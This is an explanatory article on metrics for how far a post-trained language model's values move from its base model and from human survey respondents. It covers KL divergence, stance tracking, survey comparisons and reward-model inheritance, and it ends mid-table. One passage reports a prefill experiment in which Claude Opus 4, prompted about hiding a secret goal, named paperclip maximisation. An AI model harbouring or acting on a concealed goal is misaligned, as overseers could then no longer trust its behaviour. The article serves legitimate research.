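# Measuring how far a trained language model's values sit from its base model and from humans

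## Values, base models and the two distances

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum arguments continue. The result is a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It also changes what the model will say on matters of value, such as immigration or abortion. Researchers have devised several metrics for that change. Some measure the distance from the trained model to its base model, while others measure the distance from the trained model to humans. One distance can grow while the other shrinks.

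### From base model to assistant

A base model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quizzes list questions this way. A post-trained model answers that the capital is Paris.

To predict text well, the network has to model speakers as well as grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that it needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and a model of the people arguing in a forum thread to continue the thread. Such a simulated speaker is usually called a "persona", which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

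Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on example prompts and the responses it should give. Preference optimisation follows, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked better. The developer either fits a separate reward model to the pairs and trains the language model to score well on it, classically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), or trains the language model on the pairs directly, with methods such as DPO and SimPO. Many recipes add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code.

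These recipes now use more data and more stages. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, was fine-tuned on about ten thousand examples and then trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs before a short stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, going through each twice, and some developers now train nine or more specialist models and distil them into one. So "the model before training" can mean any of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

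### What counts as a value

Nobody can read a value off a network directly. Researchers infer it from outputs, and they mean different things by the word.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value as its stance on a topic. For immigration, the researchers ask the model questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and use OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. They average the results over fifty questions per topic and five responses per question. The resulting shares of support, opposition and neutrality, called the stance distribution, represent the model's value on that topic.

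Another tradition represents values as scores on survey dimensions. In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (as listed in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, 2025). Answering survey questions gives a model or a person a score on each value, and the list of scores is a value profile. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such profiles to place 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in one ten-dimensional space.

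Economists would look at choices instead. If a model picks outcome A over B, and B over C, its choices rank the outcomes, and numbers assigned to reproduce that ranking form an elicited utility function. A preference can show even when nobody asks for an opinion. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) cites a case from Marks and colleagues in which a coin toss decides between a harmless and a harmful task. The base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats the coin as fair, but the post-trained model puts substantially more probability on whichever side leads to the harmless task.

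A model may have a neutral stance on abortion, because it declines to take sides, and still choose consistently between two outcomes related to abortion. Researchers also disagree about what the measurements capture, though this does not change how the distances are calculated. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, treat a model's "opinions" as reflecting the people involved in its design, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models have an internal value system of their own.

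### Three readings of the human-like prior

The human-like prior is the spread of values that a model learns from human-written text before post-training. The phrase is ambiguous because it can refer to the distribution of human text, the range of characters a base model can simulate, or the values of living people.

Text is not a representative sample of human values, because some groups write more of it than others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that the corpora behind many language models over-represent authors from socially dominant positions. The most prevalent authors in one large book collection are American and British writers, especially of romance, mystery and children's books. Common Crawl, whose web archive supplies many training sets, acknowledges that it over-represents English-language content. ITU (2025), the United Nations telecommunications agency,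 reports that 6 billion people are online and 2.2 billion are still offline. The people offline post nothing on the web, but their values are still part of human values. People who have died also left a great deal of text, but they can't be surveyed.

A fictional villain may take up a tiny part of a corpus and still be well within a base model's repertoire. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) makes the related point that a pretrained model produces some characters far more readily than others. Marks and colleagues worry especially about fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When they started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal, and think it likely that the model drew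 on AI characters from its pretraining text. If the human-like prior is taken to mean the base model's repertoire of characters, a wish to turn the world into paperclips does not depart from it, even though hardly any living person shares that wish.

The character reading still matters because an assistant's values may come from characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters could pass the characters' traits on to the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* says the assistant may be a patchwork, with values inherited from fragments of many speakers.

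Even when a base model answers as ordinary people, it does not reproduce them exactly. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) prompted three base models to answer economic survey questions as Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and members of other American groups. The pattern of differences between groups resembled the human one, but the differences were about 70% as large. The post-trained versions of the same models roughly doubled the differences.

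### Two distances that can disagree

In a hypothetical survey, 70% of people answer yes to a yes/no question, and the base model answers yes 50% of the time. Two checkpoints post-trained from that model, C1 and C2, answer yes 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

| | Says yes | KL divergence from base (nats) | Distance from humans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| C1 | 80% | 0.193 | 10 |
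| C2 | 20% | 0.193 | 50 |

KL divergence, expressed in nats, is a standard measure of how much a model's probability distribution differs from that of a reference model, here the base. C1 and C2 have the same divergence because 80 and 20 are equally far from 50. A developer who tracked only this number would therefore miss that C1 has moved closer to people and C2 further from them.

Measuring only the distance from humans can hide a large change in the model. Suppose humans say yes 70% of the time and the base model says yes 50% of the time. A checkpoint that says yes 90% of the time would be 20 points from humans, just as the base model was, even though it has moved 40 points.

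Real models have followed the pattern of C2. Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely models' answers agreed with those of American groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 with political moderates, while text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback, scored 0.705. Both models are old, but in 2026 Grief-Albert and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in all three of their model pairs when the models answered as individual respondents.

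### What a metric has to specify

A figure for value change means little without its reference point, the set of prompts, the direction of the change as well as its size, the noise level, and the distance between human groups on the same metric.

The reference point is easy to get wrong because the usual reference model is the checkpoint where a training stage began, which is often not the base model. In a recipe with four stages, the divergence that a developer logs during the last stage leaves out the changes from the first three. A comparison with humans also has to specify which humans. Santurkar and colleagues treat alignment as relative to a chosen group because no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. The survey date matters too, because people change their minds. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with survey answers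 from 2019.

Whether post-training moves a model closer to people or further away can depend on the prompt. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models either to answer as individual respondents or to estimate how a population would answer. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, post-training raised the average error on individual answers from 0.443 to 0.643, but lowered the error on estimates of the whole distribution from 0.460 to 0.347. The subject of the questions also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on mixtures of two groups' opinions and found a smaller shift on questions that the training data had not covered.

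To measure direction, Liu and colleagues use an agreement score. They take the questions on which a model gives either group's majority answer and calculate the share on which it gives the first group's. A score of 0.5 means equal alignment with the two groups, while 0.8 and 0.2 lean opposite ways, which the KL divergence of C1 and C2 could not show. KL divergence also ignores the order of answers on a scale. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is rated as wrong as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to match the survey. On a four-point scale, that is one step for the first model and three for the second.

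Noise comes partly from sampling. If a model's true rate of yes is 80%, a hundred answers give an estimate with a standard error of 4 points, so the 10-point gap between C1 and humans is probably real. With twenty-five answers, the standard error is 8 points and the gap could be chance. Answers also vary more on subjective tasks. Zhang and colleagues sent the same queries five times to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with settings that keep randomness low. The answers were inconsistent on more than half of the queries in a task of guessing a tweet's emoji, but stable on mathematics. Guessing an emoji is a poor proxy for making a moral judgement, but the result is reason enough to check how much a checkpoint's answers vary across repeated runs before comparing them with anything else.

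Finally, whether a ten-point gap is large depends on how much people differ from one another. If two regions of a country differ by 25 points on the question, C1's gap is within the range of ordinary human disagreement. Santurkar and colleagues found that on most topics the models of 2023 agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Zhang and colleagues report a maximum distance of 0.484 between national groups in their ten-dimensional space, and most models lie further than that from even the nearest country. This is a demanding threshold because it is the largest gap between national groups, not a typical one. But a single citizen can also lie far from every national average, so the figure by itself shows only that most models resemble no country, not that they resemble no person.

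### Drift and return

Drift here means a change in a model's values, in any direction, over training or use. Bhatia and colleagues measure it over training by subtracting the share of each stance at one checkpoint from its share at a later one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the same word for a change within a conversation, without any training. When Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, its persona gradually moved away from the assistant character.

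Return is drift back toward the human-like prior, so whether a checkpoint has returned depends on how the base model is read. If further training takes a checkpoint from 65% yes to 55% on the earlier yes/no question, its gap to the base model shrinks from 15 points to 5, while its gap to living people grows from 5 to 15. This counts as a return if the base model stands in for human text, even though the checkpoint is now farther from living people. On the character reading, the checkpoint has moved neither closer to the base model nor farther from it, because a base model can voice both people who say yes and people who say no.

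A model's return toward its base model's values also doesn't show what caused the return. Liu and colleagues prepared eleven checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement scores for Democrats over Republicans ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of the two groups' opinions could bring all eleven to equal alignment. This mix of opinions caused the shift, so there is no need to assume a pull from the base model.

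### The candidate metrics

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Weight distances compare the parameters of two checkpoints without running either. Activation distances compare the vectors inside two networks while they process the same text. Projecting those vectors onto a persona direction gives their position along a line that tracks one trait or role, such as sycophancy or likeness to the assistant. Value surveys give a model questionnaires written for people and compare its answers with theirs. Stance tracking classifies a model's free-text answers at successive checkpoints. An elicited utility function assigns each outcome a number based on the model's choices between pairs of outcomes. Weight and activation metrics can only measure the distance between models, because people have no comparable weights or activations.

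## Whether a base model has values that can be measured

Value surveys, stance tracking and elicited utility functions all rely on a model's answers. But a base model given a survey item only continues a document in which the item might appear, such as a completed questionnaire, a textbook on survey design or an angry blog post. If that continuation carries no information about values, these three metrics have no baseline for measuring change. KL divergence and the weight and activation distances avoid this problem because they don't require answers.

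### The case that there is nothing to read

The general form of the objection comes from a debate about reasoning. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, start from the principle that a test should match what training optimised. If a classifier trained only to tell benign from malignant tumours guessed gender less accurately for older patients than for younger ones, this would not show that such classifiers have a gender bias, since any ability to guess gender is incidental to their training. Correct answers are incidental to a base model in the same way, because its training rewards only likely text. Better training text would not change this, because even a good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, and a base model can do the same.

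The same argument applies to values. A base model that continues a question about immigration with "Yes, close the borders" may be writing the first line of an essay that rebuts that view. The words belong to an implied speaker, and the prompt strongly influences who that speaker is.

Liu and colleagues gave six sets of multiple-choice opinion questions to the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, and recorded the option number with the highest probability at the answer position. For every model and set, the first-listed option was the most probable on at least 94.9% of the questions, and in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and set it was the most probable on all of them. An agreement score computed from these answers would reflect the order of the options. If the Democratic majority answer comes first on 30 questions and the Republican one on the other 20, a model that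 always picks the first option scores 30/50, or 0.6, which looks like a mild Democratic lean. Liu and colleagues concluded that the outputs could not count as value preferences and left the base models out of their analysis.

That was the right decision for their study, but the result records only which option the model gave the most probability. In a hypothetical item with two options, "for" and "against", the model puts 90% on the first option when "for" is listed first, and 80% on the first option when "against" is listed first. It picks the first option both times, yet the odds of "for" are 9 to 1 in one order and 1 to 4 in the other. If position multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders, taking the geometric mean cancels that factor and gives √(9 × 1/4) = 1.5, which is odds of 3 to 2, or 60% for "for". A real model's position effect may not be so regular, but a model can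 still pick the first option every time while leaning one way on the content.

### What reward models inherit

The reward models used in preference optimisation provide stronger evidence that base models have something like values. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to score responses, so whatever the original model absorbed may carry over into the scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had given its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on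 the same preference data.

To measure the difference, the researchers used two lists of words that experts had coded by value. One list separates agency, the pursuit of individual goals (success, ability, freedom), from communion, forming and keeping relationships (love, family, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, both differences reversed. This reversal is the best reason to speak of values, because a model that gave "freedom" a high score whatever the prompt would also have ranked it highly as the worst thing.

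The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. It was also relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, and the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0. Results for the other list, which covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, were less consistent. The difference between the families on care reversed on the negative prompts, as expected. For each of authority, loyalty and sanctity, one family ranked the words higher on both positive and negative prompts, which looks more like a difference in vocabulary than in values.

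Christian and colleagues then traced the agency and communion difference back to the language models. They took the 82 nouns from the list that are single tokens in both model families and compared the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give them as replies to the same prompts. Both the pretrained and post-trained versions differed in the same way as the reward models. The interaction between word type, prompt type and model was F(1,208) = 43.2 before post-training and 58.3 after it (p < 0.001 for both). They also treated the log-ratio between two models as an implicit reward, which was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

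The difference also persisted after substantial training. The researchers trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings, saving a checkpoint every thousand steps. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then levelled off without closing. Offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even after that much data, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on both other families. Two reward models from another group still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text and may preserve its leanings as well.

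These training runs began from post-trained models, so on their own they show inheritance only from the model each run started with. Only the comparison of log-probabilities tests base models directly, and it covers just one small model from each family and single-word replies. It does answer part of the objection about format, because both base models received the same prompts and any effect of format common to both cancels out. The comparison shows a difference between two base models, but it included no human respondents, so it can't show which model is further from humans.

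Christian and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so they cannot say what in it produced the difference. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that Tice and colleagues, who did vary it, found that pretraining data about aligned behaviour could cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, although post-training weakened the effect.

### Base models beside their post-trained versions

If a base model's outputs carry information about values, they can be compared directly with those of its post-trained version. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared one such pair, the Base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They gave both models the same dilemmas, each of which set two of Schwartz's ten values against each other. For example, a proposal for mass surveillance set security against self-direction.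 GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed the two values, from 1 to 6.

Ratings for a value rose when the prompt assigned a persona who favours that value, and fell when the persona opposed it. Both the base model and the post-trained model showed this pattern. So the base model's expressed values follow the persona in the prompt, as the sceptics would predict.

The two versions diverged when the prompt declared an emergency, demanded an immediate and binding choice, and forbade compromise. The researchers calculated how far each value's rating, relative to the average of all ten, moved from the ordinary dilemma to the emergency.

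| Value | Change under pressure, Base | Change under pressure, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

A rise of almost three points for power is very large on a six-point scale. Pretraining may have given the model priorities that appear only in emergencies. It seems at least as likely that a prompt full of countdowns and casualties reads like a thriller, and that the base model continued it in the voice of a commander. The ratings fit both explanations. When prompts instead invited criticism of a value, post-training widened a difference between power and universalism that already existed in the base model. On a scale from −2 (critique) to +2 (defence), power went from −0.67 in the base model to −1.35 in the post-trained one, and universalism from +0.15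 to +0.58. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory because it rests on a single pair of models.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that post-training shifted several model families in different directions. Their scenarios set a local custom against a personal preference. At a dinner in India, for instance, a guest can wait for the host or start eating while the food is hot. After post-training, Llama allowed the personal preference much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward following the custom, with Mistral moving the furthest.

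The researchers randomised the order of the two options, which makes a habit of picking the first option detectable but doesn't remove it. A model with that habit would allow the preference about half the time. Post-trained Qwen allowed it in roughly 13% of cases and base Qwen in even fewer, so base Qwen wasn't just picking by position. It may have favoured the wording of one option. For DeepSeek and Mistral, which moved toward custom, some of the shift could be explained by the base model choosing partly at random.

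Borah and colleagues could look for the cause only in the developers' published descriptions of the models. Meta describes Llama's post-training as aimed at helpfulness and safety, which is consistent with a greater willingness to accommodate what a person wants. The developers of Mistral and DeepSeek describe little beyond fine-tuning on instructions. None of the developers discloses the full data or the reward criteria, and the researchers treat the link to post-training as a correlation.

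Opposite shifts of this kind are a problem for any single estimate of what post-training does. For each of the ten values, Zhang and colleagues, in their study of 106 models, fit the regression

v = β₀ + β₁ log N + β₂ S + β₃ F + ε

where v is the model's score on the value, N its number of parameters, F its family and S its stage, coded 0 for a base model and 1 for a chat model. The coefficient β₂ is the average difference between chat and base models of the same size and family. If post-training raises a score by 0.2 in one family and lowers it by 0.2 in another, β₂ comes out near zero, even though both families changed. To catch this, the regression would need a separate stage effect for each family.

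Researchers have barely begun to separate the values that come from pretraining from those that come later. Bhatia and colleagues leave the question to future research and refer readers to an early exploration by Minder and colleagues (2026).

### Ways of questioning a base model

Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens takes the least compute of any method, since it needs no sampling and no judge, and it returns a full distribution over the options. However, the layout of the question can affect the result. How much this distorts the result depends on how much of the distribution the researcher keeps. Liu and colleagues kept only the top option and found nothing usable. Grief-Albert and colleagues kept the whole distribution over first tokens as a secondary check, and reached the same broad conclusions as with their main method, which doesn't use listed options.

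Researchers can instead use a minimal cue to get free text from the base model. Bhatia and colleagues append the word "Response:" to each question, sample up to 256 tokens, and have GPT-4o classify the stance. Two of the researchers checked a hundred classifications and agreed with 92% of them. The cue removes the list of options, but it narrows the range of likely documents to those in which a labelled response follows a question. People who write such documents may be more measured than people who argue in forums. GPT-4o also has no label for off-topic continuations. "Neutral" is the obvious choice for these, so a base model's neutrality on immigration may partly reflect failures to answer.

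Few-shot examples, which are questions with answers already filled in, teach the format far more firmly, but they also influence the content of the answers. Three sample answers from someone who trusts the government make a fourth such answer more likely, because the document now has an author with known views. Grief-Albert and colleagues left out examples when they asked base models to estimate how a population would answer, to avoid influencing the models' prior assumptions. This made the output more variable, so they averaged several completions.

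For individual opinions, the same researchers wrote the prompt as an interview. The interviewer asks the question, and the base model writes the participant's reply in its own words. An earlier exchange in the prompt can establish the participant's background, for example that they are a Republican. A second model, the judge, then matches each reply to one of the survey's answers. This method avoids the position effect and produces text that a person can check, but it adds the judge's errors. Agreement between the judge and an expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

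The interviews recovered real but limited information. Measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares), the base models beat a flat guess, which gives every answer an equal share, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Measured by Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less, they beat it in 20 of 21. The evidence was clearer for the relationships between groups. When the researchers ranked pairs of groups by how far apart their answers were, the base models' ranking correlated with the human one at 0.61 to 0.75. A model that was only reacting to the layout of a prompt would be unlikely to place Democrats and Republicans in roughly the right relation to other groups.

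### A distribution over speakers

The objection from Chan and colleagues bites when someone treats a base model's output as its own attempt at an answer. It has much less force if the aim is to find out what various speakers would write, because likely text is then exactly what the researcher wants to sample. In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer y,

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | s, x)

where s runs over the possible speakers. The factor p(s | x) is how probable each speaker is given the prompt, and p(y | s, x) is how that speaker would answer. Cues, few-shot examples and interview framings all change p(s | x), so they change the reading even though the model stays the same. "The base model's values" can therefore mean this distribution over speakers under a stated prompt. It cannot mean one speaker's view, and averaging does not turn it into one.

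Suppose a survey item runs from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and when we sample a base model many times, half the speakers it produces answer 1 and half answer 5. The mean is 3, which none of the speakers answers. Now compare two post-trained models, one that always answers 3 and one that always answers 5.

| Distance from the base model | Always answers 3 | Always answers 5 |
|---|---|---|
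| Difference of means | 0 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 2 | 2 |
| Total variation distance | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference in mean scores between the neutral model and the base model is zero. The total variation distance between them is as large as possible, because the neutral model shares no answer with any of the base model's speakers, while the partisan model still gives the same answer as half of them. The Wasserstein distance from the base model is the same for both models. A researcher who reports only mean scores would therefore call the neutral model a faithful copy of its base model, although training has removed both of the views that the base model could express.

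Value profiles have the same problem across questions. If a researcher gives a base model each questionnaire item in a separate prompt, each answer may come from a different speaker. Suppose half the speakers rate tradition at 6 and self-direction at 1, and the other half do the reverse. About a quarter of the profiles built from separate prompts will then have 6 on both, which is true of no speaker. Putting all the items in one prompt keeps the speaker more consistent, because earlier answers provide evidence of who is speaking, but the first few answers, which may be accidents of sampling, then influence the rest.

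## KL divergence from the reference model

Most developers who train with human feedback already record how far the model has moved from a reference model. Lambert notes that most implementations in 2026 subtract a KL term from the reward to keep the two models close. This measurement needs no questionnaire or judge and works on any text, but it counts every change in the probabilities, including changes unrelated to values.

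### One token and a whole response

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let π be the trained model, π₀ the reference model, and h the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The KL divergence at the next token is

D(h) = Σᵥ π(v | h) · ln[ π(v | h) / π₀(v | h) ]

where v runs over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up. The divergence for a whole response is therefore the sum of D(h) over its positions, averaged over the responses that the trained model writes. This sum grows with length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 30-token response comes to 0.6 nats and a 300-token response to 6, so a KL figure means little until its publisher says whether it is per token or per response.

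KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Checkpoint C1 answers yes 80% of the time, and its base model answers yes 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.193 nats with C1 first in the formula and 0.223 nats with the base model first. The gap is much wider for rare answers. The table shows two such cases, one where training nearly removes a view that the reference model expressed 10% of the time, and one where training introduces a view that the reference model almost never expressed.

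| Share of answers voicing the view | Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀) | Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rises from 0.01% to 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Reverse KL, which puts the trained model first, responds strongly to answers the model gains in training, while forward KL responds strongly to answers it loses. If the share in the first row fell to zero, forward KL would become infinite, while reverse KL would stay near 0.11. The usual training penalty is reverse KL, so a developer who logs only the penalty has a weak signal of whether minority views are being lost.

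There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate reverse KL from samples. In Lambert's implementation, the trained model generates a response and both models process it once. The program then sums the log-probabilities each model gives to the response's tokens and subtracts the reference model's total from the trained model's. For C1, a sampled "yes" gives ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 and a sampled "no" gives ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. A single sample can be negative even though the true divergence never is. With a hundred samples the standard error is 0.055, so an estimate of the true 0.193 could easily come out at 0.1 or 0.3. Estimating forward KL requires samples from the reference model instead.

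KL divergence requires both models to assign probabilities to the same tokens, which is simple for two checkpoints of one model but awkward for models with different vocabularies. Humans don't supply token probabilities, so KL in this form can measure only the distance between models.

### What the penalised objective favours

With a KL penalty, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

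J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, E is the average over responses that π writes, and β sets how much reward each nat of divergence costs. The best π has an exact formula. Writing the KL term as an average turns the objective into

J(π) = −β · E[ ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

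π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln π₀ + r/β = ln π* + ln Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · ln Z(x)

The last term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

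Suppose the reference model outputs "yes" half the time, and "yes" earns one point more reward than "no". With β = 1, the odds of "yes" become e to 1, a probability of 73%. With β = 0.5, they become e² to 1, a probability of 88%. With β = 0.1, the model almost always outputs "yes".

The formula implies that two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds that the reference model gave them. If a reward model scores arguments for and against abortion equally, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. Real training only approximates this optimum, so stance tracking can be used to check whether stances shift under PPO with a KL penalty.

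Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty defines the target distribution, and reward alone would define a bad one. Without the penalty, the optimal model gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward, or splits it among tied ones, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They acknowledged that their account did not explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence in actual training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence between KL-penalized RL and Bayesian inference again for agents that act over several steps.

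### Reading the log-ratio as a reward

Solving the same formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · ln Z(x)

The Z term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the difference in their rewards is β times the difference in their log-ratios. DPO relies on this, and Christian and colleagues used the log-ratio as the implicit reward to compare "Freedom" with "Love".

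The log-ratios also recover the direction that KL discards. C1 raised yes from 50% to 80%, and C2 lowered it to 20%.

| | Log-ratio for yes | Log-ratio for no | Implicit preference for yes, in units of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | +0.47 | −0.92 | +1.39 |
| C2 | −0.92 | +0.47 | −1.39 |

For studying values, the log-ratios of individual responses are more useful than their average, the KL divergence, provided there are candidate responses to compare. They show which responses training made more probable relative to others. They don't show that a developer rewarded those responses. Log-ratios can be computed for any two models with overlapping outputs, even if the training between them involved no reward, and a change can be a side effect of training on something else.

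DPO can have the side effect of moving probability to responses that nobody compared. Lambert explains that it widens the margin between the chosen and the rejected response, often by making both less probable. Suppose the chosen response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. Their log-ratios are −0.69 and −2.30, so the implicit reward correctly favours the chosen response, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that were not in the training data.

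### The reference is often not the base model

*RL with KL penalties* describes π₀ as a pretrained model, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also takes the pretrained model as the prior in the Bayesian reading. In practice, according to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model (the checkpoint after SFT) and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. The "prior" in this literature is therefore usually a model that has already learned to be an assistant, which differs from the human-like prior.

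Suppose a base model answers yes to a moral question 50% of the time, SFT raises this to 95%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 96%. The final model's KL divergence is 0.001 nats from the SFT model and 0.53 nats from the base model, so measuring only from the SFT model leaves out almost all of the change.

A large KL from the SFT model can also mislead. If SFT takes the model from 50% to 80% on this question and later training takes it back to 50%, the KL from the SFT model is 0.223 nats, even though the final model is identical to the base on this question. This is a reason to measure KL from both the base model and the SFT model. Adding the KL divergences from successive training stages would not help, because they don't sum to the divergence between the first and last models.

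### KL as a budget for reward

In reward modelling, researchers came to treat KL as a resource that training uses up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a model for reward-model scores before its real quality declines. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the researchers used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller, imperfect reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against them. All the language models started from an SFT checkpoint, which also served as the reference for KL.

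Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the copies' scores kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of KL, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the curves were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)  
reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. The resulting KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for a thousand responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Their reason, which applies equally to values, was that some changes to a model raise KL without affecting reward, while a well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially with only a small increase in KL.

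They also found that an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold reward available at a given KL. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Later work also plotted results against KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO-style training, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how large the KL budget should be for a given number of human comparisons. These curves can help a developer decide when to stop training, but a model's values could change at any point along them.

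### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The case for KL as a general measure of change is stronger in research on forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their old ability.

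To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a problem small enough to run thousands of times. They first trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict this lost accuracy. An R² of 1 would mean that the curve predicted forgetting perfectly.

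| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
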